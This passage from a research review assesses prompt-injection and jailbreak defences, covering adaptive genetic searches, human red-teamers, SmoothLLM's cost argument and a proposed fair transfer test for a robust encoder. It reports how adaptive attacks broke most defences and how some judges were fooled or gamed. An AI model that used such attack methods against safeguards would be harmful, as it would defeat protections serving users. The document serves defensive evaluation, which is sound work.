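Nasr and colleagues mention success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, against more than 95% for their own search. The very low rates occur when the underlying model already resists the fixed attack. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted it every time with no added defence, but the genetic search then succeeded on 75% of targets. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly affected even the fixed attack, which succeeded 28% of the time with the defence and 30% without it.

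GPT-5 Mini is the clearest exception to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and with 80 targets, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would break this model too, which is plausible but untested.

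Human attackers did better still. On 29 combinations of defence, model and task that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. The group comparison somewhat favours the humans, because many people worked on each target and the search ran only once.

### What the retests do not claim

Nasr and colleagues do not claim that every defence is worthless, though their title and headline figures could suggest it. They warn that the success rates cannot be compared across defences, because they followed each defence's own test procedure and used different attacks. They did not study how hard each defence is to break, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

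Nasr and colleagues also left out a class of defences in which an assistant decides on all its actions before reading any untrusted material, so injected text cannot change the plan. Such an assistant cannot do tasks in which the right action depends on what it reads. These defences were excluded because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore cover defences that try to make a model ignore or detect bad input, but not systems that restrict what the input can affect.

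The results also don't show that adversarial training is ineffective in general. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures in the second group to training against fixed or weak attacks. They say that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness, at least within the space of attacks used, when it optimises new attacks during training. Chen and colleagues trained SecPO on much stronger injections than those used for Meta-SecAlign, and it later withstood most attacks from a genetic search of the same length, though human attackers have not yet had the same chance to break it.

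### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reasonably reply that a defence that skilled attackers can break may still be worth having if it stops less skilled ones or makes attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice. Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM burdens the attacker more than the defender, because GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one attack string, while SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to stop it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, describing filters as a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attacks.

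Some of their own results support the reply more strongly. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% with MELON. At those rates, an attacker needs about 9 submissions on average without MELON and 250 with it. A service that notices 250 suspicious documents could act before the attacker succeeds. However, the success rate was often higher with Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Protect AI Detector than without them. The participants may have improved between challenges, so these rates are a poor measure of how much harder or easier a defence makes an attack.

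The results for the automated search are less reassuring. Meta-SecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, and Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it from 13 to 14. An attacker can easily make a few dozen queries. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where breaking a system takes more computation than anyone has available. They would not consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could defeat it in a day.

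A comparison of the compute used by attacker and defender should also count how often each side uses it. An attacker searches for a jailbreak once and can then reuse or publish it, whereas SmoothLLM multiplies the compute needed for every request, including legitimate ones. For a service with a million requests a day, running ten copies of each adds nine million model runs a day, as many as GCG would use to produce 35 attack strings. Increasing the compute an attack requires is more useful against prompt injection, if the attacker has to tailor each attack to a particular victim and task.

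Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on the resources an attacker needs with and without the defence, and on the burden the defence places on everyone else. Few papers report these numbers. The reply is a good argument for using an imperfect defence alongside others, but it does not justify advertising a chatbot as resistant to jailbreaks because it passed a test, when a better attacker would have broken its defence within hours.

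### Designing a fair transfer test

The company with the robust encoder could find out what its encoder does against jailbreaks. It would build two chatbots that differ only in the encoder and measure four rates of harmful compliance. Let B₀ and A₀ be the rates for the ordinary chatbot without and with an attack, and B_d and A_d the same rates for the defended one. The share of the attack's effect that the defence prevents is

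$$1 - \frac{A_d - B_d}{A_0 - B_0}$$

On the MiniGPT-4 figures above, noise training alone scores −53% because the attack added more harm after the training than before. Adding purification raises the score to about 110%, meaning the adversarial image did slightly less harm than an ordinary picture. The company should publish all four rates as well as the score, because the score doesn't capture the benefit of a lower baseline. It should also measure compliance under random noise of the same size as the attack, so that harm any noise would cause isn't attributed to the attacker's optimisation.

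Detecting a fall in compliance from 30% to 20% with 80% probability takes about 290 independent requests for each chatbot, many more than the 40 in some of the image tests. Tests also need several adversarial images, because results from one image may reflect luck in the search that produced it.

The tester should put the same effort into attacking both chatbots, optimising new images against each one with the same number of restarts until more steps stop helping. Equal effort is harder to define for randomised defences. If the attacker has to average over 20 noisy copies at every step, the same number of queries allows only a twentieth as many steps. The most informative result to report is therefore a curve of success against queries, which defenders also need if they want to argue that a defence makes attacks take more effort. The tester can easily check the search by comparing pixel budgets.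 If a larger budget yields fewer harmful answers, as happened in some of the jailbreak tests on LLaVA, the attack is missing images that would have worked.

To test transfer between goals, the company has to keep some goals out of the defence's development. An encoder trained only on photographs meets this requirement in training, but its developers may still have tuned it on a public jailbreak benchmark. Someone other than the developers should choose the held-out harms and keep them secret until the encoder is final. The attacker should be free to optimise for those harms directly, instead of reusing an image made from derogatory sentences.

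Finally, the attacker should know how the defence works and be able to change method when one fails. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. People should attack the defence too, alongside the automated methods, and should read a sample of the answers that the judge marks as harmful. Robey and colleagues found that some judges counted a model's complaint about garbled text as a successful jailbreak, and in the tests of StruQ, the learning attacker got a high score by repeating one string many times.
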